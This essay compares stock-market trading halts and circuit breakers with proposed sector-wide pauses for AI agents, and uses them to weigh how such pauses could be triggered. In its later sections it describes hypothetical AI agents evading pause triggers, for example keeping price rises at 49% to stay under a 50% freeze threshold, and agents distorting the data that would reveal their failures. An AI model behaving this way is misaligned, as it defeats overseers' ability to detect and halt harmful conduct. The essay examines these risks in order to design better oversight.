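# Stock-market circuit breakers and trading halts as models for containing sector-wide AI malfunction

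## The crashes of 1987 and 2010 and the trading halts that followed

A trading halt is a temporary stop to trading in one security, such as a company's shares, or in a whole market. Exchange officials can call a halt at their discretion. A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when a measured quantity, usually a price fall, crosses a set threshold. The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, the year after its worst one-day crash. They stop all share trading in the country when a broad index falls by a set percentage (originally a set number of points). The country added rules for individual shares after another crash in 2010.

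Central bankers and AI researchers now propose similar pauses for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act through tools or accounts with little human involvement. A traveller might give an agent a credit card and a destination, and the agent compares flights, books one and pays. The proposals address sector-wide AI malfunctions, in which many AI systems in one industry behave harmfully at once because of a shared fault, shared inputs or misaligned aims (goals that differ from what their owners intended). Suppose every hotel in a city lets a pricing agent set its room rates, and all the agents read the same events calendar. If the calendar lists a large festival by mistake, every hotel triples its prices overnight, although no single hotel has done anything unusual.

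Could a regulator pause a whole industry's AI systems as an exchange pauses a stock market? An order or automatic rule of that kind is a sector pause. It is broader than a kill switch, which cuts off one participant or system while the rest carry on. ("Circuit breaker" is also the name of a method for training language models to break off harmful output and of a software pattern for isolating a failing service, and neither is the subject here.)

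### How an exchange works and how a spiral starts

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and to sell that nobody has yet accepted. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes how the Chicago futures exchange matches orders by price-time priority. The best price trades first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. If two buyers each want 100 shares at $50 and a third wants 100 at $49, someone who sells 150 shares at once gets $50 a share, and the earlier $50 buyer's order is filled in full. Someone who sells 250 uses up both $50 orders and gets $49 for the last 50 shares. A large seller in a hurry therefore pushes the price down simply by using up the highest offers to buy.

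How far the price moves depends on liquidity, the ability to trade quickly and in large volume without much effect on the price (staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1998). Much of it comes from intermediaries, firms that buy when others want to sell and expect to resell soon afterwards. They have limited money and appetite for risk, so they will only buy so much.

In a feedback spiral, each round of an action, such as selling, causes the next. Many investors leave standing instructions, known as stop-loss orders, to sell if a share drops to a certain price. One large sale can push the price down to that level and trigger those orders, and the added selling then pushes the price down to the level where the next group of investors had chosen to sell. This can happen without any new information about the company.

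### 19 October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The broader S&P 500 index fell 20.5%. President Reagan appointed a panel under the investment banker Nicholas Brady to find out why. Its report, known as the Brady report, reconstructed the week from transaction records (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988).

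The decline had begun the previous Wednesday with fairly ordinary bad news. The US trade deficit was about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected, and members of a congressional committee moved to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. The Dow had lost more than 250 points by Friday's close. The panel put much of the blame for what came next on portfolio insurance, a strategy that large investors such as pension funds used to protect themselves against a falling market. A computer model calculated how much of a fund to hold in stocks and how much in cash at each level of the market. The fund sold stocks as prices fell and bought them back as prices rose. Most portfolio insurers did this through index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because futures were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate stocks.

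If a fund holds $100 million in stocks and the market falls 10%, its holding is worth $90 million. According to the panel, the typical model then required the fund to sell more than 20% of its portfolio, which is at least $18 million of stock. If only one fund follows this rule, its sales barely move prices. But if many funds follow it and their combined sales push prices down another 10%, the fund's remaining $72 million shrinks to about $65 million, and it sells another fifth, or $13 million.

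Many funds used portfolio insurance, and the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms estimated that it covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of stocks at the time. By Friday, the market had fallen 10% and the models required sales of at least $12 billion, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. One client learned over the weekend that it should sell 70% of its remaining stocks on Monday. Other traders understood the formulas, could see that the insurers were behind schedule, and sold first in the hope of buying back at lower prices.

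On Monday the insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of stock, more than 40% of futures volume excluding the exchange's own market makers. Index arbitrageurs, traders who profit from gaps between the prices of futures and the underlying stocks, bought the cheap futures and sold the stocks, which spread the selling from Chicago to New York. After about 2 p.m., delays in the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system made this trade unattractive, and many arbitrageurs stopped. Without their buying, futures fell further. The huge gap between futures and stock prices then frightened off stock buyers, and the Dow dropped almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter of trading.

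Only about 3% of publicly traded shares changed hands over the whole decline, yet stocks lost about $1 trillion in value. The panel wrote of an "illusion of liquidity." Each insurer had adopted a strategy that would have worked if it had been the only one selling, but they all sold at once.

It is still debatable how much of the crash portfolio insurance explains. Ruder (1988), then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, reported that the agency's staff had concluded that no single factor was responsible for the crash's size and breadth. The Brady panel's figures are consistent with that view. Three portfolio insurers accounted for just under $2 billion of the roughly $21 billion of stock sold in New York on Monday, which was a large amount for three sellers but less than a tenth of the total. They had a much larger share of the futures market,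 and the argument for blaming them rests mainly on how pressure there spread to stocks.

The following day provided an unplanned test of a halt. Prices rose at the opening, then the futures market fell 27% between 10:00 a.m. and 12:15 p.m., when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading. Insurers could no longer sell futures, and the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed just after 1 p.m., the insurers began selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. Later that afternoon, several large companies announced share buybacks, and the market turned upward. Some companies had also announced buybacks before the suspension, which may have contributed to the midday rally. The insurers' return to selling is easier to explain, because their models still required sales after the suspension.

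### The Brady report's case for halts

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms nevertheless recommended circuit breakers, partly because markets had halted anyway. Order systems had clogged, phone lines had jammed, specialists (the dealers responsible for trading in particular stocks) had stopped trading some of their stocks, and exchanges had closed at different times and for different reasons. The panel argued that the choice in a violent market was between halts that officials had planned and "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

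A planned halt would give firms time to settle debts and confirm that everyone was solvent. This mattered a great deal on 20 October, when false rumours that clearinghouses (the bodies that guarantee trades) were failing made dealers and banks wary of one another. The panel thought a general breakdown of credit had been possible. A halt would also let traders see how far sellers outnumbered buyers, and give investors who thought prices were low time to buy.

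The panel's remaining argument was that trading halts would also affect behaviour before a crash. If everyone knows that trading can stop, a fund has less reason to believe it can sell enormous amounts in a few hours, and is less likely to adopt a strategy that depends on doing so. The panel therefore wanted the rules in place well before a crisis, as part of the ordinary terms of trading.

The panel acknowledged that a halt can trap investors who want to leave the market and disrupt hedging, the practice of holding one position to offset losses on another. It also warned that halting only one market could make matters worse in others, as the failure of New York's order system had done in futures on the Monday. It wanted halts to cover stocks, options and futures together.

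### 6 May 2010

By 2010 most trading was electronic, and the next crash lasted minutes. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, published their joint findings on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). Kirilenko and colleagues reproduce the core of the official account.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, markets were already volatile and liquidity was thinning. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge stocks it owned. It used a program that aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This could cause a spiral, because the program sold faster whenever other traders became more active, whatever the reason.

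The first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, along with other intermediaries and some longer-term buyers. Arbitrageurs bought futures and sold stocks, as in 1987. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders in the E-mini order book had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Trading restarted through a reopening auction, which gathers orders after a halt and sets one price at which trading resumes, and the futures price began to recover.

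Kirilenko and colleagues examined every account that traded the E-mini on the day of the 2010 crash and the three days before it. They found that the most active intermediaries, the high-frequency traders, kept to the same trading pattern while prices collapsed, but the slower market makers changed theirs. Neither group had the capacity to absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts. Their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts over the four days. This fits an economic model by Huang and Wang, which the paper discusses. In that model, standing ready to trade all day is costly, so intermediaries commit too little to absorb a sudden wave of selling, and the price has to fall a long way before anyone will buy the rest.

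Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. According to CME Group, which owns the Chicago futures exchange, the consulting company Accenture traded at one cent and the consumer goods maker Procter & Gamble at $39.37, both about two minutes after the E-mini pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from small investors' stop-loss orders. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier level, and most securities were again trading at plausible prices. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

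CME Group argued that the shares kept falling because orders moved from the New York Stock Exchange to other trading venues, possibly ones with fewer buyers. The exchange had slowed trading in Accenture and Procter & Gamble under its own rule for stocks under stress, and the other venues had no matching rule. CME had an obvious interest in drawing attention away from its own market, though the timing of the trades is consistent with its explanation. In CME's account, the problem was coverage, the share of the relevant activity that a halt stops, because New York's rule applied to only one of the several exchanges where the shares traded.

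### The halt rules, 1988 to 2012

The US market-wide circuit breakers did not trip in the 2010 crash. Before then, they had tripped on only one day, in October 1997. The table gives the main changes up to the revision that followed the 2010 crash.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| October 1988 | First market-wide circuit breakers: one hour's halt after a 250-point fall in the Dow, two hours after 400 points |
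| July 1996 | Halts cut to 30 minutes and one hour |
| Early 1997 | Thresholds raised to 350 and 550 points |
| April 1998 | Thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30% of the Dow |
| June 2010 | Pauses in single stocks, as a pilot scheme |
| May 2012 | Approval of limit up-limit down and of new market-wide thresholds |

The first rules applied to stocks, options and index futures together, as the Brady panel had wanted. When the SEC approved them, it noted that they were not meant to keep prices from reaching new levels. Their weakness was that the thresholds were set in points rather than percentages. In 1988 a fall of 250 points was about 12% of the Dow. By July 1996 the index had risen and the same fall was only 4.5%, well within what markets could handle, so regulators pressed the exchanges to raise the thresholds. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points, which was still low.

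On 27 October 1997 the Dow reached the first threshold at 2:36 p.m., after a fall of 4.54%, and trading stopped until 3:06. When it resumed, prices dropped quickly to the second threshold. That halt was to last an hour, so the market closed for the day at 3:30, half an hour early. The next day the Dow fell at first but finished up 4.71%. Staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded that the first halt had been unnecessary. They found no serious loss of liquidity, no backlog of orders and no widespread panic. Most traders had waited for the market to reopen. The Dow had fallen by as much on 11 earlier days since 1945.

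Six months later the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds, which the New York Stock Exchange converted into points each quarter. They also shortened or dropped some late-day halts, so that a 10% fall near the end of the session would no longer prevent an orderly close.

The 2010 crash exposed a different gap, because individual stocks collapsed while the index stayed above the first threshold for a halt. On 20 May 2010 the chairman of the SEC described work with the exchanges on a limit to how far a stock could move before trading in it paused. The agency approved these pauses as a pilot scheme on 10 June, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *SEC Approves New Exchange Rules Addressing Extraordinary Stock and Market Volatility*. But a mistaken order could halt a stock by producing a single absurd price. This had happened a number of times, according to the Harvard Law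 School Forum on Corporate Governance's *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (2012).

The replacement was limit up-limit down (LULD), a US rule that requires trading venues to prevent trades outside a moving price band for each share, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. A mistaken order should therefore no longer produce an absurd price. The SEC approved the plan on 31 May 2012, together with tighter market-wide circuit breakers, and scheduled both to begin on 4 February 2013, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *SEC Approves "Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Tighter Circuit Breakers*.

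The new market-wide rules replaced the Dow with the S&P 500 and lowered the first threshold from 10% to 7%. The SEC calculated that a 7% threshold would have tripped 13 times since 1962, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The revision partly reversed the lesson regulators had drawn from 1997, that halts should be very rare. To compensate, it made the halts shorter. White & Case explained that a 15-minute halt would give traders enough time to judge the decline and decide on their orders, and would be less disruptive than the old halts of up to two hours.

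### Systems that persist and systems that adapt

Stock markets have given regulators practice with two kinds of behaviour that complicate any pause.

A system is persistent if the cause of its harmful behaviour remains during a pause, so the behaviour resumes when the pause ends. A cracked pipe, for example, stops leaking when someone closes the main tap and leaks again when they reopen it. The portfolio insurers of 20 October 1987 were persistent in this sense.

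An adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to a halt or the expectation of one. When a price nears a halt threshold, for example, traders may rush to act before trading stops and so push the price towards the threshold. This is called the magnet effect.

An AI agent can be both persistent and adaptive. The hotel-pricing agent is persistent if the false festival is still in the calendar when its owner switches it back on. It is adaptive if it has learned that any price rise above 50% triggers a freeze, and now raises its rates by 49% at a time.

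## How a trading halt is triggered

A circuit breaker is a short algorithm. A computer measures a price or an index, compares it with a reference value, checks whether the gap has reached a threshold (and sometimes how long it has stayed there), and sends a message that stops trading. The rules now in force differ most in the reference value they use, which largely determines the kinds of fall they detect.

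### The market-wide levels

The US market-wide circuit breakers compare the S&P 500 with its closing value on the previous trading day. A fall of 7% (Level 1) or 13% (Level 2) stops trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% (Level 3) closes the market for the rest of the day. If the index closes at 6,000 on Monday, Tuesday's thresholds are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

Levels 1 and 2 can each trip only once a day, and only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. Eastern time. From 3:25 until the normal close at 4:00, only a 20% fall stops trading.

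The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, reviews how the breakers worked when they tripped four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the index, issues a new value every second. A central data processor compares each value with the three levels and sends an alert when the index crosses one. Each exchange then halts the shares listed on it, and other trading venues follow. In March 2020 this stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities and about 900,000 series of options.

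CME Group did not receive the processor's data, so its staff joined a conference call, waited for the New York Stock Exchange to announce the halt, and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

### Limit up-limit down

LULD applies to individual shares. Its reference price is the average price of trades in the share over the previous five minutes, so it moves during the day. The band extends a fixed percentage above and below that price. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) contains the exchanges' full rules.

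The percentage depends on the share's tier and price. Tier 1 contains the shares in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large companies, along with heavily traded exchange-traded products (mostly funds that trade like shares). Tier 2 contains almost everything else. For shares above $3, the band is 5% either way in Tier 1 and 10% in Tier 2. In both tiers, the band is 20% for shares from $0.75 to $3. For shares below $0.75, it is 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the percentages double for all of Tier 1 and for Tier 2 shares at $3 or less.

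The processor updates the band's reference price only when the average has moved at least 1% from it, and each reference price lasts at least 30 seconds.

A share enters a limit state when the lowest offer to sell is at the bottom of the band, or the highest offer to buy is at the top. The band then freezes. If traders fill or cancel all the orders at that price within 15 seconds, normal trading continues with a new band. Otherwise the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, then tries to restart trading with a reopening auction.

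### A sudden fall and a slow one

Suppose a Tier 1 share has averaged $100 over the past five minutes, so its band runs from $95 to $105. At 11:00:00 an investor starts selling a huge block of shares and will accept any price down to $90. Within two seconds the sale has used up every offer to buy at $95 or more. Nobody may trade below $95, so the unsold shares stay on offer at that price, and the limit state begins at 11:00:02. If buyers take all of them by 11:00:17, trading carries on. If not, the exchange pauses trading in the share until about 11:05:17.

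This fall reached the band because it happened before the average could move much. If the share trades once a second, the average covers 300 trades, so two low prices lower it by only a few cents.

Now suppose that many investors sell gradually, and the price falls from $100 to $90 over 20 minutes, at a steady 50 cents a minute. The average also falls, staying about $1.25 above the price, and the band moves down with it.

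| Minutes since the fall began | Price | Five-minute average | Reference price | Bottom of band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 5 | $97.50 | $98.75 | $99.00 | $94.05 |
| 10 | $95.00 | $96.25 | $97.03 | $92.18 |
| 15 | $92.50 | $93.75 | $94.15 | $89.44 |
| 20 | $90.00 | $91.25 | $91.35 | $86.78 |

After ten minutes the share trades at $95, the price that triggered the limit state in the sudden fall, but the bottom of the band has dropped to $92.18. The price stays more than $2 above the bottom of the band throughout, so it never triggers LULD. On the same assumptions, a steady $10 fall over seven minutes would not trigger LULD either, but one over six minutes would.

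This is partly deliberate, because the exchanges wanted to block mistaken trades and brief collapses in liquidity while leaving room for "more fundamental price moves". A slow decline also gives buyers time to decide that the share has become cheap. But a feedback spiral can be slow too, if each group of sellers takes a few minutes to react to the last, and LULD would not stop it. The market-wide breakers use a reference value that stays fixed all day, so a 7% fall in the index triggers Level 1 whether it takes one minute or five hours. They would therefore catch a slow spiral if enough large companies fell together.

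### LULD at night

The exchanges made no substantive changes to LULD in 2025, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). They spent much of the year preparing for overnight trading. Several exchanges scheduled it to begin at 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter of 2026.

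The SEC approved the overnight rules on 5 August in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). They apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. and use two reference prices, the day's official closing price and the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The price band runs from 20% below the lower price to 20% above the higher one, with a minimum distance for low-priced shares, and stays fixed all night. A share that closes at $50 and has risen to $54 by 7:45 p.m. can trade overnight between $40 and $64.80.

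At night, venues block trades outside the price band but do not pause trading automatically. The share's main exchange may halt trading, which then cannot restart before 4 a.m. The exchanges told the SEC that they expected too little liquidity at night for a reopening auction to work well. They plan to study the first months of trading and propose permanent rules in 2027, probably with bands that move.

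### Stop logic and velocity logic

Futures exchanges need faster triggers, because a cascade of stop orders can start and finish in less than a second. In the 2010 crash, the E-mini set off CME Group's safeguard by falling 12.75 points in about half a second. It lost the last 6 of those points within five milliseconds.

That safeguard, stop logic, pauses the matching of orders when cascading stop orders push the price beyond a set range, according to Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade*. A related rule, velocity logic, pauses matching after any excessively fast price move, whatever kind of order caused it.

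CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a halt triggered by a rapid price move. The exchange sets a number of ticks (the smallest steps in which a price can move) and a length of time. If the price moves by more than that number of ticks within that time, the exchange stops matching orders, but traders can still enter, change and cancel them. When a timer runs out, the exchange's computer calculates the price at which the waiting orders would trade. If that price falls within a widened range, the market reopens. If not, the timer restarts, up to a maximum number of rounds. The length of the pause therefore depends partly on the orders that arrive during it, whereas a Level 1 halt lasts a fixed 15 minutes.

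Share-index futures also have slower triggers outside the stock market's normal hours. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* lists a two-minute pause if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour, and an overnight limit of 7% in either direction. When the price reaches the 7% limit, trading can continue, but not at prices beyond it.

### Korea's stages and sidecars

South Korea's market-wide rule resembles the American one but also requires the fall to last for a set time. On 28 July 2026 the KOSPI, the country's main share index, opened 5.26% lower and kept falling, led by the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. The exchange stopped trading after the index had been down more than 8% for over a minute, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

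The rule has stages at 8%, 15% and 20%. At 8% and again at 15%, trading stops for 20 minutes, and the exchange then gathers orders for ten minutes and sets a single price for them. At 20% the market closes for the day.

Earlier that morning the exchange had activated "sidecars" on both the KOSPI and the smaller KOSDAQ market. A sidecar temporarily restricts program trading, in which computers place orders for whole groups of shares, when futures prices move sharply. Other investors can keep trading. A sidecar disrupts the market less than a full halt, but it addresses only one possible cause of a spiral and works only if program trading is the important one. On 28 July the KOSPI kept falling until it reached the 8% threshold. It is impossible to tell from one morning whether it would have fallen faster without the sidecar.

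### Why a price can trigger a halt automatically

All these rules depend on a share price or an index being a single public number that updates many times a minute. A computer can check it continuously, and traders can see how close a halt is. Officials do not have to decide during a crash whether it is bad enough to halt trading, or defend that decision afterwards to people who lost money because they could not sell.

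Price is also closely tied to the harm, because investors lose money when it falls and the fall is part of any feedback spiral.

A price threshold can't distinguish a justified fall from a panic. If a drug company's main product turns out to be dangerous, its shares should lose value, and a halt only delays the correction. An unnecessary halt matters less when it lasts a few minutes, because buyers and sellers can decide whether the fall was justified once trading resumes.

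### False alarms, missed falls and late halts

Designers reduce false alarms by requiring a fall to last for a set time or by preventing trivial orders from triggering the rule. Korea requires the fall to last one minute, and LULD pauses trading only if a limit state lasts 15 seconds. Exchange operator Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* notes that a single odd-lot order (one smaller than the standard trading unit) cannot cause a limit state. The LULD Plan Operating Committee reported that US shares entered 97,195 limit states in 2025 and that only 10,763 of these, about 11%, led to a pause, so the 15-second wait avoided many interruptions. The figures cannot show how many of the pauses were useful, because nobody knows how prices would have moved without them.

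The market-wide thresholds were too low in 1997 and too high in 2010, when the Dow fell about 9%, just short of the 10% then required. The MWCB Working Group also noted that the old rules allowed no Level 1 halt after 2:30 p.m. The 2010 crash began at 2:32, so the Dow would have had to fall 20% to stop trading. The 2012 revision moved the cut-off to 3:25 p.m.

The present levels are a compromise between those two mistakes. The working group conceded that nobody could set them with "surgical precision", but it saw no reason to change them. The four days in March 2020 were the only ones since LULD began on which the index had fallen 7%. This is reasonable evidence that ordinary markets don't trip the threshold, but much weaker evidence that 7% is better than 6% or 8%, since declines between 6% and 8% are very rare.

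A trigger can also be late. On 9 March 2020 the S&P 500 crossed the 7% threshold at 9:34:13 a.m., about four minutes after the market opened. Connault (2020), writing for the exchange operator IEX, estimated that the shares in the index had in effect already lost 7% by 9:30:01. The official index lagged because it uses each stock's previous closing price until that stock first trades that day. At 9:30:03, only 200 of the 369 index members listed on the New York Stock Exchange had traded, so the index still included many of Friday's closing prices.

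### Why the working group kept the index

SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, had passed the 7% mark at about 9:10 that morning, before the stock market opened. Using SPY or the E-mini as the trigger would have removed the delay. The MWCB Working Group considered both, along with six other share indices, but kept the S&P 500.

Its main objection was that a single product's price can jump for reasons unrelated to the wider market. On 21 December 2020, a burst of orders drove SPY from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. A similar sudden drop on a day when the market was already down could have halted trading in every share in the country by mistake. A fund or futures contract may also have its own trading pauses, which would leave the market-wide rule without a current price. An index of 500 companies is much harder to distort with one order.

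The group also looked for a measure that covered many industries, was familiar to traders, and was calculated by a clear and reliable method. The S&P 500 did well on these criteria, but only one company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculated it. The company ran three data centres, in New Jersey, Chicago and London, but had no fully independent backup. The group called this a single point of failure, and the company said it intended to have another organisation calculate the index separately.

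### The search for a similar number in AI

A regulator who wanted to pause AI agents across a hospital system, a payment network or a power grid would need an indicator to trigger the pause, as a fall in the S&P 500 triggers a market-wide trading halt. Researchers have proposed various indicators, but what can be measured differs greatly across the three sectors.

Power grids are the closest parallel to stock markets. Every generator on a connected grid runs at nearly the same frequency, 60 hertz in the United States and 50 in Europe, and the frequency drops when demand exceeds supply. Operators measure it continuously, and automatic relays already disconnect some customers if it falls too low. But the frequency can stay normal while a problem develops. Suppose AI agents manage batteries for many utilities, and all of them wrongly forecast a mild evening. As demand rises, the agents drain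 the batteries to keep the frequency steady. The frequency stays normal until the batteries are nearly empty, and a pause at that point would come too late to refill them.

In payments, some failures are visible within seconds. If AI agents at several banks suddenly reject half of all card purchases, the rejection rate will jump. If they approve fraudulent purchases instead, the payments will count as successes until customers read their statements and complain, so the harm could continue for weeks while the approval rate improved.

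Triggers are hardest to design for hospitals. An agent that recommends slightly excessive doses of a drug might damage patients' kidneys over several days, and the damage would appear only in later blood tests. Data on death rates would arrive even later, and death rates also rise for other reasons, such as a bad flu season. A regulator could track how often doctors reject the agents' advice, with no delay in the data. But doctors who have come to trust an agent may stop checking its advice, so the rejection rate could fall even as the advice got worse.

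A regulator that compares this week's dosing errors with last month's average could miss a gradual decline in quality, because the decline would also raise the average, just as the slow fall in the share price lowered the LULD band. Comparing errors with a fixed standard would catch the decline, but it would also produce false alarms whenever hospitals began to treat sicker patients, unless someone kept adjusting the standard.

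An AI system may also influence the numbers meant to reveal its failures, even without any intent to deceive. A fraud-detection agent that labels payments as honest or fraudulent produces the data for the fraud rate, so the frauds it misses are not counted. An adaptive system could also learn which readings lead to a pause and avoid them, as with the hotel-pricing agent that keeps each increase to 49%. Traders can push a share price too, but they have to risk money to do it, others can profit by trading against them, and they don't calculate the S&P 500 themselves. A hospital agent that writes the patient notes produces the data itself, without risking money or having anyone trade against it.

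An independent auditor could help by examining a random sample of patients or payments without using the agent's own records, although this takes time and staff. A regulator could also combine several measures, but would have to balance false alarms against missed malfunctions. If ten measures each gave one false alarm a year, all at different times, and any one of them could trigger a pause, there would be ten needless pauses a year. Requiring all ten to agree would prevent those pauses, but would miss any malfunction that left even one measure looking normal.

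## What a pause does to a falling market

A halt does not make any company worth more, so if prices stop falling after one, the cause must be something that buyers, sellers or their computers did or could not do during the halt.

### How a halt can bring buyers back

*Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) presents a mathematical model in which investors hold back from buying shares they consider cheap. A wave of selling reaches intermediaries first. They buy what they can afford to hold, expecting to resell to pension funds and other investors who judge a share by its long-run value. Those investors arrive later, and each must place an order before knowing the price.

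A fund that thinks a share is worth $50 and sees it trading at $46 can't be sure of paying $46, because the price may change before its order arrives. It might pay $44 if few other buyers turn up, or $52, more than it thinks the share is worth, if many turn up at once. Greenwald and Stein called this uncertainty transactional risk, and it grows with the amount of selling the market has to absorb. A cautious fund therefore buys less. Intermediaries can foresee this, so they expect to hold the shares they buy for longer and offer less for them, which pushes the price down further.

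The fund could name a maximum price instead, but if worse news arrives before it can cancel the order, someone will sell to it at a price that is now too high.

A halt that ends in an auction removes much of this uncertainty. Traders can see roughly how many shares are for sale, and each fund states how many it would buy at each price. Everyone then trades at a single price, and no fund pays more than it offered.

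The effect on the price can be large. Suppose investors want to sell one million shares at any price, and ten funds each value the share at $50. In an auction, each fund would buy 25,000 shares for every dollar the price is below $50. At $46, each fund buys 100,000 shares, and together they buy all one million. If transactional risk halves what each fund will buy at any given price, the price has to fall to $42 before they buy them all. The halt therefore gets the sellers $4 more per share.

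This works only if the funds learn something about the waiting orders during the halt and still think the share is worth $50. If bad news has cut their estimate to $42, the same auction produces a price of $38.

### Mistakes, margin and automatic selling

A halt also gives people time to find mistakes. If a trader means to sell $10 million of shares and types $10 billion, the order can move the whole market before anyone at the firm notices. A few minutes may be enough to spot the error and cancel the rest of the order, or to find out that an alarming headline is false.

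Some investors need a pause to raise cash. An investor who buys $100,000 of shares with $50,000 of borrowed money has $50,000 of their own at stake. If the shares fall to $70,000, only $20,000 of that is left, and the broker will usually demand more margin, a deposit that protects the lender against further losses. If the investor doesn't deliver it, the broker sells the shares, which pushes the price down and leads to margin demands on other investors. During a halt, the investor can transfer cash and clearinghouses can collect what their members owe. The hour-long halts of 1988 were better for this than today's 15-minute halts, which may be too short to arrange a loan.

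Halts can also interrupt automatic selling. Suppose a share trades at $96 and investors have placed stop-loss orders at $95, $94 and $93. One large sale can trigger the orders at all three prices within a second, before any new buyer reacts. If trading pauses after the $95 orders trigger, buyers have time to place orders at $95 and $94, and the remaining stop-loss orders may never trigger.

A pause is less effective against a program that sells according to how far the price has already fallen. When Chicago's futures market reopened in 1987, portfolio insurers still had most of their selling to do, and they resumed it.

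### What traders lose

A halt prevents people from selling even when they need to. A fund that owes departing investors cash by the end of the day may sell bonds if it can't sell shares. The halt then moves some of the selling to another market, where prices may start to fall too.

Traders also learn from prices. A fund that values an airline's shares at $30 might reconsider if other investors keep selling them at $20, because those investors may know something about the airline. During a halt the fund has no new trades to learn from. Waiting orders partly substitute for trades, but traders can cancel or change them without cost, so they are weaker evidence of what anyone would pay.

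The exchanges took this problem seriously after March 2020. A task force they had formed with trading firms and regulators recommended that share-index futures reopen before the shares themselves. CME Group adopted the idea in October 2020, according to the MWCB Working Group. Its index futures now restart ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, so stock traders can see five minutes of futures prices before shares reopen. The change gives traders better information but slightly reduces the coordination that the Brady panel wanted.

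A halt may frighten investors who were not worried before, and the expectation of one may bring selling forward, which is the magnet effect.

### Five seconds in 2010

The five-second pause in E-mini futures on 6 May 2010 fits Greenwald and Stein's argument well. When it began, offers to buy had almost disappeared. The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC reported that selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers appeared. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and then rose.

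The mutual fund's large sale was less than half finished at the pause, and its selling program kept running until about 2:51 p.m., while prices were rising. The market therefore absorbed more of the fund's contracts while recovering than it had while falling, which suggests that the return of buyers mattered more than any break in the program's selling. The program set its pace by the previous minute's trading volume, and a five-second pause cuts that volume by only a twelfth if trading is otherwise steady.

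The pause may also have interrupted a cascade of stop orders, which the safeguard is designed to detect. The two effects are hard to separate. Five seconds is too short for most people to read the news, form a view and place an order, so the first buyers to return were probably computers or traders who were already watching. The price may also have fallen far enough to attract them anyway, and might have turned a few seconds later without a pause.

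### The four halts of March 2020

The four Level 1 halts of March 2020, each after a 7% fall, were the first US market-wide halts since 1997. The table summarises the MWCB Working Group's timeline.

| Date | Trading stopped | Reopening began | After reopening | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | Rose to 5.5% down, then fell | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | Rose a little, then fell | 9.5% |
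| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | Resumed lower, recovered, fell again late in the day | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | Fell further, then rallied | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. This does not show whether the halts worked, because they are meant to make a fall more orderly, not necessarily smaller.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts "appear to have had the intended effect of calming volatility" and had done no harm. Its main evidence was the second-to-second movement in the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell. It compared the four halt days with January 2020, before the crash, and with the other trading days between 24 February and 1 May. Volatility was generally higher on the halt days than in either period, but it soon subsided after trading reopened and settled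 at about the level of the other turbulent days.

The group also counted the LULD pauses in individual shares after each reopening. More shares paused at the top of their price bands than at the bottom, because many prices bounced back. On 18 March, however, the two numbers were about equal.

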